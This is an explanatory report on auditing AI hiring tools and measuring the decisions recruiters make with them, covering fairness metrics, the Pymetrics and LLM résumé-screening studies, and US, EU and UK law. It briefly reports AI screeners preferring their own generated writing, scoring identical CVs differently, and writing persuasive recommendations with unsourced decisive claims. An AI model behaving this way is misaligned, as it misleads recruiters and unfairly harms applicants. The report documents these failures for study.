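# Testing hiring tools together with the people who use them, before deployment

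## How hiring tools advise people, and what there is to measure

A hiring tool is software that scores, ranks, recommends, summarises or interviews job applicants. Employers use them mostly where applications far outnumber posts. The *Key findings* of a 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, give the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles.

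Few of these tools make hiring decisions on their own. A typical tool gives a recruiter or manager a score, a ranking or a paragraph of text, and that person then chooses. The choice is an assisted decision, and the person and the tool together form a hybrid team. Vendors and auditors can run a tool-only test, in which they put applications through the software and examine its output with no user present. But applicants are affected by the assisted decision, which may be quite different from the tool's output.

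### What a tool produces at each stage

Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a policy brief from an American think tank, splits hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection.

In sourcing, a recruiter looks for people who might want the job. LinkedIn Recruiter, for example, takes a search query, a job posting or the profile of an ideal candidate and returns a ranked list. In *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 recruiters and human resources staff in 2020 about using such software. Some recruiters found candidates much faster with it, and one paid for it personally after the employer refused to. Others cared less about the matches and used the software to learn the vocabulary of an unfamiliar role or to find contact details, and the quality of the ranking probably mattered little for those purposes.

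Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, review 40 works on recruitment software and describe newer sourcing tools called "recruiting agents", which search the open web, keep track of a case and choose their next step based on what they find. Some can also write to candidates if the employer allows it.

Screening reduces the pool of applicants, and Brookings says it is often the most consequential stage. It may start with what recruiters call "kill questions", yes-or-no items that remove people the employer could not hire, such as those without the right to work in the UK. Tools then score the remaining applicants. A résumé scorer can use current employees' résumés and sales figures to learn which keywords successful staff tend to use, and then score new applicants on those keywords. Other scores come from written tests, recorded video answers or games. The vendor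 Pymetrics, for example, sold games from which its algorithms derived traits such as "decisiveness". The recruiter sees a score, a rank or a coloured band, usually on a dashboard, sometimes with the applicant's answers beside it.

At the interview stage, software may score a transcript, or conduct the interview itself and send the recruiter a report. The ICO found employers using tools that evaluated the language, tone and content of candidates' speech to predict personality types, though it saw no use of emotion detection in video. Tools now also use language models to add prose to the scores. Zhao and Wei describe a design in which the tool marks each job criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown and cites the evidence. They also identify a way such tools can fail, which is to write a persuasive recommendation whose decisive claim has no source. A recruiter who reads only the summary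 can't tell that the source is missing.

People still mostly make the final choice. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded shows that a system can safely make the final employment decision alone. People Matters' *52% of recruiters use AI tools* reports on a survey by Willo, a vendor of interview software, which found that recruiters use AI for early screening and summaries, while people still decide on job offers.

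Having a person make the final choice is weaker protection than it sounds, because each stage can only consider the candidates who got through the previous one. If a search never returns a qualified person, or a low score removes them at screening, even the most careful interviewer cannot choose them.

### Automation and assistance

A tool automates a decision when its output takes effect without a person seriously considering it, and assists when a person does consider it and could decide otherwise. The same software can do either. Under the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a human must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Setting the tool's weights in advance does not count, because that happens long before anyone judges a particular applicant.

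A case study from the regulator, the ICO, shows how a tool meant to assist a manager can easily end up making the decisions. The tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and gives the manager every candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button. The same manager, using the same tool, therefore makes assisted decisions about some applicants and passes on automated ones about others.

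Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed their tools only supported decisions. According to the ICO's *Introduction*, the regulator contacted 37 employers during 2025, read their privacy notices and risk assessments, and watched some of them demonstrate the software. It concluded that 16 were likely to be automating decisions about candidates. This figure does not show how common the practice is, because the ICO picked employers that already looked likely to use such tools, partly from case studies on vendors' websites. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) also notes that the employers took part voluntarily and that the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation.

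Tools also differ in their authority to act. Zhao and Wei grade tools by whether they may observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, or carry it out, and they separately record who makes the employment decision. A tool may conduct an entire interview on its own and still leave the decision to a recruiter.

### How many employers keep a person in the decision

Nobody has a good figure for this. Even estimates of the share of employers that use hiring tools depend heavily on who asks. SHRM, the American professional body for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives its sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees,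 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. If large employers also receive more applications each, the share of applicants who encounter such software is higher than the share of employers that use it.

Vendors report higher use of AI in hiring. Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 52% already use structured AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). The *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) from Hirevue, which sells interview software, puts AI résumé screening at 43% in a survey of over 3,100 hiring managers. Some of the difference from SHRM's 27% may be due to growth during 2026, and some is probably due to the choice of respondents.

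On the human role the surveys seem to contradict each other outright:

- Resume Genius, a résumé-builder, found that 32% of hiring managers say AI ranks or recommends candidates while humans make all final hiring decisions. Another 22% use AI strictly for administration, and 19% let it screen out some candidates by rules that humans set, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*.
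- MyPerfectResume, also a résumé-builder, found that 65% say AI rejects applicants before any human review. The figure appears in O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. The method note in MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) describes the respondents as 1,000 US human resources employees, reached in March 2026.
- Resume.org, another company in the résumé business, found that just 26% require human oversight for every rejection, as HR Tech Feed's *Survey* reports. HR Dive gives the sample as nearly 1,400 full-time workers.
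- Zinc, a British background-checking platform, surveyed 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment staff, and the ICO cites its finding that 37% automated rejections entirely.

Much of the conflict comes from differences between the questions. An employer can truthfully say that a person makes the final hiring decision and also that no one looks before an applicant is rejected, because the final decision involves only the few applicants who were not rejected earlier. The 65% also calls for some caution, because companies that sell résumé help gain when applicants worry about automatic rejection.

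The ICO's evidence covers far fewer employers than the surveys do, but the ICO examined hiring procedures, while the surveys relied on employers' own descriptions. The ICO found such descriptions unreliable because employers tended to overstate how much people were involved. The safest reading is that people usually decide who is hired, and that nobody knows how often a person seriously considers a rejection.

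### One slate of eight candidates

An invented example introduces the measures. Eight people apply, four women (Ana, Beth, Carla and Dina) and four men (Ed, Frank, George and Hugo). Four of the eight are truly suitable. A recruiter sees all eight together, as a slate, and may invite four to interview.

| Candidate | Suitable | Tool's score | In the tool's top four | Recruiter's choice without the tool |
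|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 80 | yes | no |
| Beth | yes | 69 | no | yes |
| Carla | no | 52 | no | yes |
| Dina | no | 55 | no | no |
| Ed | yes | 91 | yes | yes |
| Frank | yes | 88 | yes | no |
| George | no | 84 | yes | no |
| Hugo | no | 71 | no | yes |

The **selection rate** is the share of a group's candidates who pass a given stage. The tool's top four includes one of the four women and three of the four men, so the selection rates are 25% for women and 75% for men.

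The **impact ratio** is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 25% / 75% = 0.33. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 needs justifying, and some legally required audits use the same ratio.

The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of suitable candidates who get through. The tool's list includes three of the four suitable candidates (Ana, Ed and Frank, but not Beth), so its TPR is 3/4 = 75%.

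The **TPR gap** is the TPR for women minus the TPR for men. The list includes one of the two suitable women (50%) and both suitable men (100%), so the gap is 50 − 100 = −50 percentage points.

The impact ratio can show no disparity even when the TPR gap is large. Suppose someone invites Ana, Beth, George and Hugo. Women and men both have a selection rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00, but both suitable women were invited and neither suitable man was, so the TPR gap is +100 points. Brookings similarly notes that a screening model may show no disparity in selection rates even if it predicts perfectly for one group and no better than chance for another.

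TPR is also much harder to obtain than the impact ratio, because it requires knowing which applicants are suitable. The example gives their suitability, but an employer has to use a stand-in such as performance reviews, which are themselves subjective and never exist for the people it turned away.

A more accurate score may not change the shortlist, either. If a new version of the tool lowered Hugo's score from 71 to 60, Beth would correctly rank above him, but the top four would stay the same. The improvement could help someone only if the recruiter read past fourth place.

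### The same slate with a person and a tool

In a **three-way comparison**, people alone, the tool alone, and people using the tool each judge the same candidates. The third result can vary because it depends on how the recruiter responds to the tool's scores. Here are four possible responses.

| Who chooses | Invited | Selection rate, women / men | Impact ratio | TPR | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
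| Tool alone | Ana, Ed, Frank, George | 25% / 75% | 0.33 | 75% | −50 |
| Recruiter alone | Beth, Carla, Ed, Hugo | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
| With the tool: copies its top four | Ana, Ed, Frank, George | 25% / 75% | 0.33 | 75% | −50 |
| With the tool: changes nothing | Beth, Carla, Ed, Hugo | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
| With the tool: swaps Beth for George | Carla, Ed, George, Hugo | 25% / 75% | 0.33 | 25% | −50 |
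| With the tool: swaps Carla and Hugo for Ana and Frank | Ana, Beth, Ed, Frank | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |

**Reliance** is how much the tool's output changes the person's decision. Only the names on which the two lists differ help measure it. The recruiter would have invited Ed anyway, so inviting him doesn't show reliance. Decisions get worse when the recruiter follows the tool's errors, as in dropping Beth for George, or rejects its good advice, as in keeping Hugo and leaving out Frank.

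**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. A recruiter would show it by repeatedly choosing the candidate with the higher score, such as George over Beth because 84 is more than 69. **Algorithm aversion** is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. This recruiter finds two suitable people alone and the tool finds three, so a recruiter who never changed their choices in response to the tool would end up with one fewer suitable person than by following it.

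**Complementarity** means that people using the tool do better than both people alone and the tool alone. On TPR, only the bottom row qualifies, with 100% against 50% for the recruiter alone and 75% for the tool alone. Copying the tool's top four raises the recruiter's TPR from 50% to 75%, but that only matches the tool alone. An employer who saw only the rise could easily mistake it for complementarity. The row in which George replaces Beth is worse than either the recruiter or the tool alone.

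Testing the tool alone would give a TPR of 75% and an impact ratio of 0.33 in all four cases. Depending on the case, however, its users would invite between one and four of the suitable candidates to interview, with an impact ratio of either 0.33 or 1.00. When does a tool's own score predict what its users will decide, and what must someone test before deployment when it does not?

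## What audits of the tool alone find, and what the law requires

A tool-only audit usually compares the tool's scores or recommendations across groups of applicants. The applications can be real, taken from an employer's or vendor's records, or written by the auditor.

Real applications show how the tool treated the people who applied. But if women score lower than men, the auditor often can't tell whether the tool or the mix of applicants is responsible. To avoid this problem, the auditor can invent pairs of résumés that differ in only one respect, such as the name. If the scores differ consistently across many pairs, the name must be the cause. However, invented résumés may not resemble the ones the tool will process in use.

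Either way, the auditor usually ends up with a selection rate for each group and an impact ratio. A small group can fall below 0.80 by luck, so auditors who follow American practice also check that the difference is statistically significant. The usual requirement is that z is at least 1.96, where

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of 500 men and 45% of 40 women. The impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.86, which falls short of statistical significance. With 400 women and the same rates, z is about 4.5. A disparity that would draw scrutiny at a large employer can therefore go unnoticed at a small one.

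### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first study to follow hiring algorithms in real use across many employers. It uses records from Pymetrics, a vendor of assessment games, from December 2018 to December 2022. The records include about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

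For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 got a "recommend". On average, 58% of the applicants for a position were recommended.

The tool passes the four-fifths test when all positions are pooled. It recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately, following American guidelines, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. The tool would have recommended about 40,800 more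 applications if it had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the top group's rate in those positions.

Pooling hides this because disparities in different jobs can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers for the university's AI institute, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The true extent may be larger than the study reports, since only 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did.

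The second finding is that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce.

The researchers also had Pymetrics run a sample of past applicants through its other models, as if each person had applied for every job. This produced about 465,000 judgements, covering 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the researchers assumed that people apply only for jobs somewhat like those they had already tried, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions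 had been independent. No study of recruiters could produce this result, because recruiters asked to judge the same people so many times would remember them or tire.

The researchers do not know how hiring managers used the recommendations. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, reasoning that nobody could read all the applications when a position received 2,404 on average. That is reasonable at such volumes, but they also cite work on smaller pools in which recruiters shortlisted candidates from the bottom half of a ranking 18–31% of the time. The study also has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the tool, so its data do not support Stanford HAI's claim that these tools "increase racial bias".

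### Whether the scores mean anything

A tool can have an acceptable impact ratio even when its scores are close to random. Two other audits checked more basic properties: whether a tool gives the same application the same score, and whether it ranks a better candidate above a worse one.

Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 and described the tests in *Humanless Resources?*. The testers set up ten identical listings for a technologist job and ten identical candidates, and sent one candidate to each listing. They then sent all ten candidates to a single listing, and repeated the procedure for a legal officer job. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

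The testers also had ChatGPT write a CV from the wording of the job description. Unlike the human-written CV, it named no employers or universities, yet both platforms tended to score it higher. Two jobs on two platforms are too few to show how common these faults are, and Manatal describes its AI features as a beta version, but the tests do show that the faults exist in products on sale. A user study could hardly have found the first fault, because a recruiter who gives the same CV two different marks might have changed their mind.

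Checking whether a tool picks the better candidate is harder, because someone has to know who the better candidate is. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) solved this by generating pairs of résumés. For each of 186 job descriptions, they had a language model write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one, two or three of those qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added preferred ones to make a stronger candidate. In each pair, one candidate has all the other's qualifications and more, so any sensible screener should prefer that person. The screener could also decline to choose.

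The table gives, for four of the nine models, the share of pairs in which each model chose the better candidate. The ranges arise because two different language models wrote the résumés.

| Screening model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

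Newer and larger models did better, so the models of late 2026 would probably score higher than these. On real résumés, which the researchers took from a Reddit forum and altered in the same way, accuracy fell by 9 points on average. The test is also easier than much real recruiting, because no pair requires weighing one candidate's experience against another's degree, as recruiters often have to do.

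In a second test, the two résumés were equally good and differed only in signs of race and gender, so the right response was to decline to choose. Most models chose someone in more than 10% of pairs. Where awards or memberships made the candidates' race and gender explicit, the models wrongly preferred White men 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. In the Pymetrics results, by contrast, the disparities were mainly against Black and Asian applicants, so an employer can't infer the direction of one tool's bias from an audit of another.

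For most models, over 90% of the errors on unequal pairs were failures to choose, and the rest were choices of the weaker person. Castleman and colleagues regard abstaining as the safer error because a person can then look at the case, but whether it is safer depends on what that person does. A recruiter who reads both résumés carefully spends a few more minutes, while one who takes "no clear difference" as a reason to reject both denies a qualified applicant the job. The tool's output is the same in both cases.

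### Applications written by software

Many applicants now write with the same language models that employers use for screening. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model rates its own writing higher. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common and had several models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then compared its own version with the human one, which gave the same facts about the candidate.

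The larger models mostly chose their own version, with a bias of 67% to 82%. The bias is the percentage of the time a model picked its own text minus the percentage of the time it picked the human text, so a bias of 82% means about 91% against 9%. To rule out the possibility that the machine-written text was simply better, the researchers controlled for features such as length, tone and complexity, and had 18 people judge a sample of the pairs. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote for themselves. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

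These numbers probably overstate the effect in practice, because the screening model saw only the two summaries, not the rest of the résumé. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues varied how much the screener saw in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026). Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of the eleven also scored the applications from 1 to 10, for 414,000 evaluations in all. The most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average when the screeners saw only the letter, but the largest average gain fell to 0.12 when the CV was attached.

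The choice of model used to write candidates' letters can change a shortlist. The researchers ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV alone, gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another, and counted how many people moved between the two halves. In the worst combination, the choice of writing model alone pushed 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. Adding letters displaced about 8% of candidates even when everyone used the same model, so the mismatch roughly doubled the number displaced. The stronger candidates in that worst case had letters from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop.

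Pagan and colleagues also found that screeners rewarded similarity to the job advert's wording far more than any other feature studied. This may explain why Privacy International's CV, written from the job description, scored so well despite leaving out the employers. But the candidates in the cover-letter study had never applied for the jobs, so the size of the effect among real applicants is uncertain.

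The design could not have worked with human judges, because 414,000 evaluations at two minutes each would take 13,800 hours. But an employer who wants to know whether recruiters correct for the tool's preference for polished letters or share it would have to test some recruiters.

### What the law makes employers test

Laws on hiring tools can require evidence about the tool, or merely that a person be involved, but few require evidence about the decisions people make with the tool.

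| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must someone test the tool? | Must someone measure decisions made with it? | Must a person be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Yes, every year | No, though an audit may count them | No |
| US federal guidelines (four-fifths rule) | EEOC moving to withdraw them | Mainly if the whole process shows a disparity | Yes, from records of actual selections | No |
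| EU AI Act, employment systems | Start moved from August 2026 to December 2027 under a May 2026 deal | Yes | No | Yes |
| California civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 | No, but testing counts in court | No | No |
| Colorado | Replacement law due in January 2027 | No | No | On review of an adverse decision |
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | No | No | No |
| UK data protection law | In force | Through a risk assessment | No | Yes, or the employer must offer safeguards |

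### New York City's audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law that requires audits of hiring tools. Employers may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) specifies the calculations. For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants.

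No impact ratio fails the audit. The rules require the employer to publish the number, and they ask nothing about accuracy.

The text is unclear about whether the audit has to cover people's decisions. Someone counts as selected if they are "selected to move forward in the hiring process or assigned a classification" by the tool. In the text's example, 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview "after use of" the tool. Recruiters often choose whom to interview, so an audit based on interview invitations would measure decisions people made with the tool's help, while an audit based on the tool's scores would not.

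The result can change greatly depending on whether the auditor treats the tool as one that scores people or one that selects them. In the invented slate of eight candidates, an audit of the scores would give women a ratio of 0.33. An audit of selections that counted the invitations from the recruiter who used the tool best would give a ratio of 1.00. The public could not tell from either figure whether the auditor had measured scores or invitations, unless the summary explained the data with some care.

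The rules also favour past records over invented applications, but an employer using a tool for the first time may rely on test data or on other employers' records. An audit published before deployment may therefore describe recruiters at other companies, or no recruiters at all. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's worked example appears to merge data from several employers, the kind of pooling that hid the disparities in the Pymetrics data.

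The definition of a covered tool leaves another gap. Under *§ 5-300 Definitions* of the Rules of the City of New York, the law applies if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors. An employer who treats the score as one of several equally weighted criteria needs no audit. This exempts much of the advice that recruiters weigh, and employers decide for themselves how much weight to give the score.

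Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 findings. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same ones and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the responsible department.

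The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could at least show inspectors what a recruiter sees on the screen. Another law firm, WilmerHale, expects in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department's enforcement in general will become more aggressive under its new commissioner. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

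### The four-fifths rule and American federal law

The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978. Employers compare the rates at which they selected applicants from different groups for a job, over the whole selection process. If they find a disparity, they should examine the parts of the process, including any hiring tool. The rule therefore measures the combined effect of recruiters and software, but only after the employer has rejected real applicants, and it can't separate the tool's contribution from the recruiter's.

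The rule's future is doubtful. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines wrongly allow liability for unequal effects alone, and that the law covers only practices that show "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

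Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind them, and applicants could still sue under it. But it could be awkward for New York City, whose rules take their race and ethnicity categories from the EEOC's workforce reports. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes a vote to propose ending those reports too.

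Under the Justice Department's opinion, people who sue must show that the challenged practice caused the disparity. An audit of the tool alone doesn't show this when a recruiter uses the tool but decides whom to reject, because the recruiter might have rejected the same people anyway. Comparing recruiters' decisions with and without the tool would give either side much better evidence.

Two lawsuits may settle who is legally responsible for a tool's results. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes *Mobley v. Workday* as a test of whether a vendor can face discrimination claims, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* as a test of whether scoring applicants creates duties under the federal law on consumer reports. If vendors become liable, they will have more reason to test their tools, but probably not to test the recruiters at other companies who use them.

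### California, Colorado and Illinois

California's civil rights rules cover software that "facilitates" human decisions as well as software that makes them, so they apply to most hiring tools. The rules do not require testing, but in a discrimination case a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. The wording does not limit this to tests of the tool alone, so an employer that had also tested its recruiters using the tool could presumably cite those tests.

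The state's privacy regulator has separate rules for automated decisions, which apply to employers from January 2027. They cover decisions in which software replaces or largely replaces human judgement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer who meets those conditions falls outside the rules and doesn't have to show that the person's decisions are any better than the software's.

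Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024, would have required employers to assess the impact of their tools every year. The legislature postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that requires notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. Even the original act's assessments would have covered the tool's performance and how it was overseen, but would not have measured what the overseers decided.

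Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to require notice when employers use AI in employment decisions and to ban its discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects, so an employer can break the law through AI-assisted decisions whose effects it never measured. But the Act does not require an audit that would warn the employer beforehand.

### The EU and the UK

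The EU AI Act classifies software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Providers, mainly the vendors, must test each tool, declare its accuracy and examine its training data for bias. Three further articles concern the people around the tool.

- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.
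- Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to monitor how the system operates.
- Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including how they will arrange oversight. It covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services, along with certain credit and insurance uses, so most private employers fall outside it.

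Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do but names no test of whether overseers do it, although the word "effectively" could be read as requiring proof that they catch errors. A vendor could comply by providing an override button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and an employer could comply by providing a training course. The lack of a test is a serious gap because, in an experiment by European Commission researchers, human oversight did not reliably prevent discrimination when people were given deliberately biased advice.

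Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. A provisional deal between the Parliament and the member states in May 2026 would move the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. Employers and vendors could use the extra time to test whether their overseers notice problems with the tools.

In the UK, if a decision lacks meaningful human involvement, the employer must tell applicants about it, let them contest it and provide human intervention on request. Under the regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers who routinely agree with a system, and can't show that they really assessed its output, may not count as involved. This comes closer than the other rules to covering reliance, since an employer would need records of when its staff departed from the tool, but it doesn't require the employer to check whether they were right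 to do so.

UK employers must also assess the risks to applicants' data rights before using such tools. Non-binding government guidance on AI in recruitment suggests piloting a tool with a range of users before launch, which is the closest any of these documents comes to recommending a test of the decisions people make with a tool's help.

### Why test the tool alone

Regulators have practical reasons to concentrate on the tool. An audit without users is cheap, and the auditor can repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model. Castleman and colleagues designed their method so that an employer can generate new test pairs from its current vacancies, and a model can't have seen those pairs during training. Responsibility is also clear, because the vendor can't blame a recruiter if identical CVs get different scores.

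If an employer rejects everyone below a cut-off and nobody reads those applications, the tool's result is final for those applicants. An audit of the tool alone then measures actual rejections, provided it uses the employer's real applicants and cut-off. The high-volume jobs in the Pymetrics data probably come close to this. An employer that screens this way has no reason to wait for an experiment with recruiters before fixing a disparity in the scores.

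The cut-off is not obvious, though, because Pymetrics clients saw different displays. Some saw "recommend" and "do not recommend", others saw a third, "highly recommend" band or coloured labels, and others saw five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues applied the two-way division throughout, as the vendor advised. The scores are the same in each display, but a manager who would stop at "do not recommend" may well read on if the applicant appears in the second-lowest of five tiers.

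Above the cut-off, a good audit result does not guarantee fair decisions. Even a neutral tool can leave its users' decisions unequal, as can be formally proved. A bad result is also ambiguous, because recruiters might correct the disparity or might have produced a worse one without the tool. To find out, an employer needs a three-way comparison on candidates whose suitability it can judge independently.

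## Why a tool's own score does not determine the result

Suppose a recruiter goes through applications one at a time, and for each one the tool recommends either an invitation or a rejection. Three numbers determine how often the recruiter ends up making the right decision:

- *a*, the tool's accuracy, meaning the share of its recommendations that are right
- *c*, the chance that the final decision is right when the tool is right
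- *w*, the chance that the final decision is right when the tool is wrong

The tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the recruiter gets a share *c* of those right. It is wrong in the other 1 − *a*, and the recruiter gets a share *w* of those right. Together,

assisted accuracy = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*w*

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes the two parts of this sum as correct adherence and correct overrides. A tool-only test measures *a* but not *c* or *w*.

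The recruiter and the tool together beat the tool alone when *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*w* is greater than *a*, which rearranges to

(1 − *a*)·*w* > *a*·(1 − *c*)

The left side is the share of all decisions in which the recruiter corrects the tool's error, and the right side is the share in which the recruiter wrongly overrides a good recommendation. As the tool improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more good recommendations to override, so the condition gets harder to meet. The table shows this for a recruiter who wrongly overrides 5% of the tool's good recommendations.

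| Tool's accuracy | Share of its errors the recruiter must correct to beat it |
|---|---|
| 70% | more than 12% |
| 80% | more than 20% |
| 90% | more than 45% |
| 95% | more than 95% |
| 98% | impossible |

### How a better tool can give a worse result

If *c* and *w* stayed the same, a more accurate tool would help whenever *c* is higher than *w*. But they can change with the tool. Say an employer replaces a tool that is 70% accurate with one that is 80% accurate.

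| Tool and recruiter | *a* | *c* | *w* | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 70% | 95% | 50% | 81.5% |
| New tool, recruiter behaves as before | 80% | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| New tool, recruiter checks less | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| New tool, recruiter trusts it less | 80% | 85% | 50% | 78% |

In the last two rows, the tool is 10 points better but the decisions are 3.5 points worse. The recruiter who checks less would have lost the whole benefit of the new tool once *w* fell to 27.5%.

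Recruiters could trust a tool either more or less after it improves. Earlier research that Schoeffer and colleagues review found that people quickly come to over-rely on automation that performs well and under-rely on automation that doesn't. The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has modelled one reason for over-reliance, which is that people have less to gain from making an effort when the tool is better. The errors that remain after an improvement may also be harder to spot. A recruiter will notice that a tool has missed a degree, but probably not that it has slightly overvalued a type of experience. Trust could fall, however, if the more accurate tool gives recommendations that recruiters find harder to understand.

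An employer can't work out *c* and *w* just from software logs that show how often recruiters accept its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a tool that is right in 7 cases out of 10, with a user who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. All 10 decisions are right if the user's three overrides fall on the tool's three errors, but only 4 are right if the overrides all fall on good advice. A user who couldn't tell good advice from bad, and so accepted 70% of each, would be right 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% for a user who accepted every recommendation.

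An employer can at least detect some failures from the logs. A tool that is 90% accurate makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations, so a recruiter who overrides more than 20 must reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that a user whose acceptance rate is below 2*a* − 100%, where *a* is the tool's accuracy, always does worse than the tool. An employer that knows the tool's accuracy could check this without finding out which candidates were suitable. However, a high acceptance rate can result from either careful review or no review at all.

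The formula needs some care with shortlists. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. But a recruiter who drops an unsuitable candidate from a shortlist of four may replace them with another unsuitable candidate. In that case, *w* is lower than the rate at which the recruiter notices errors.

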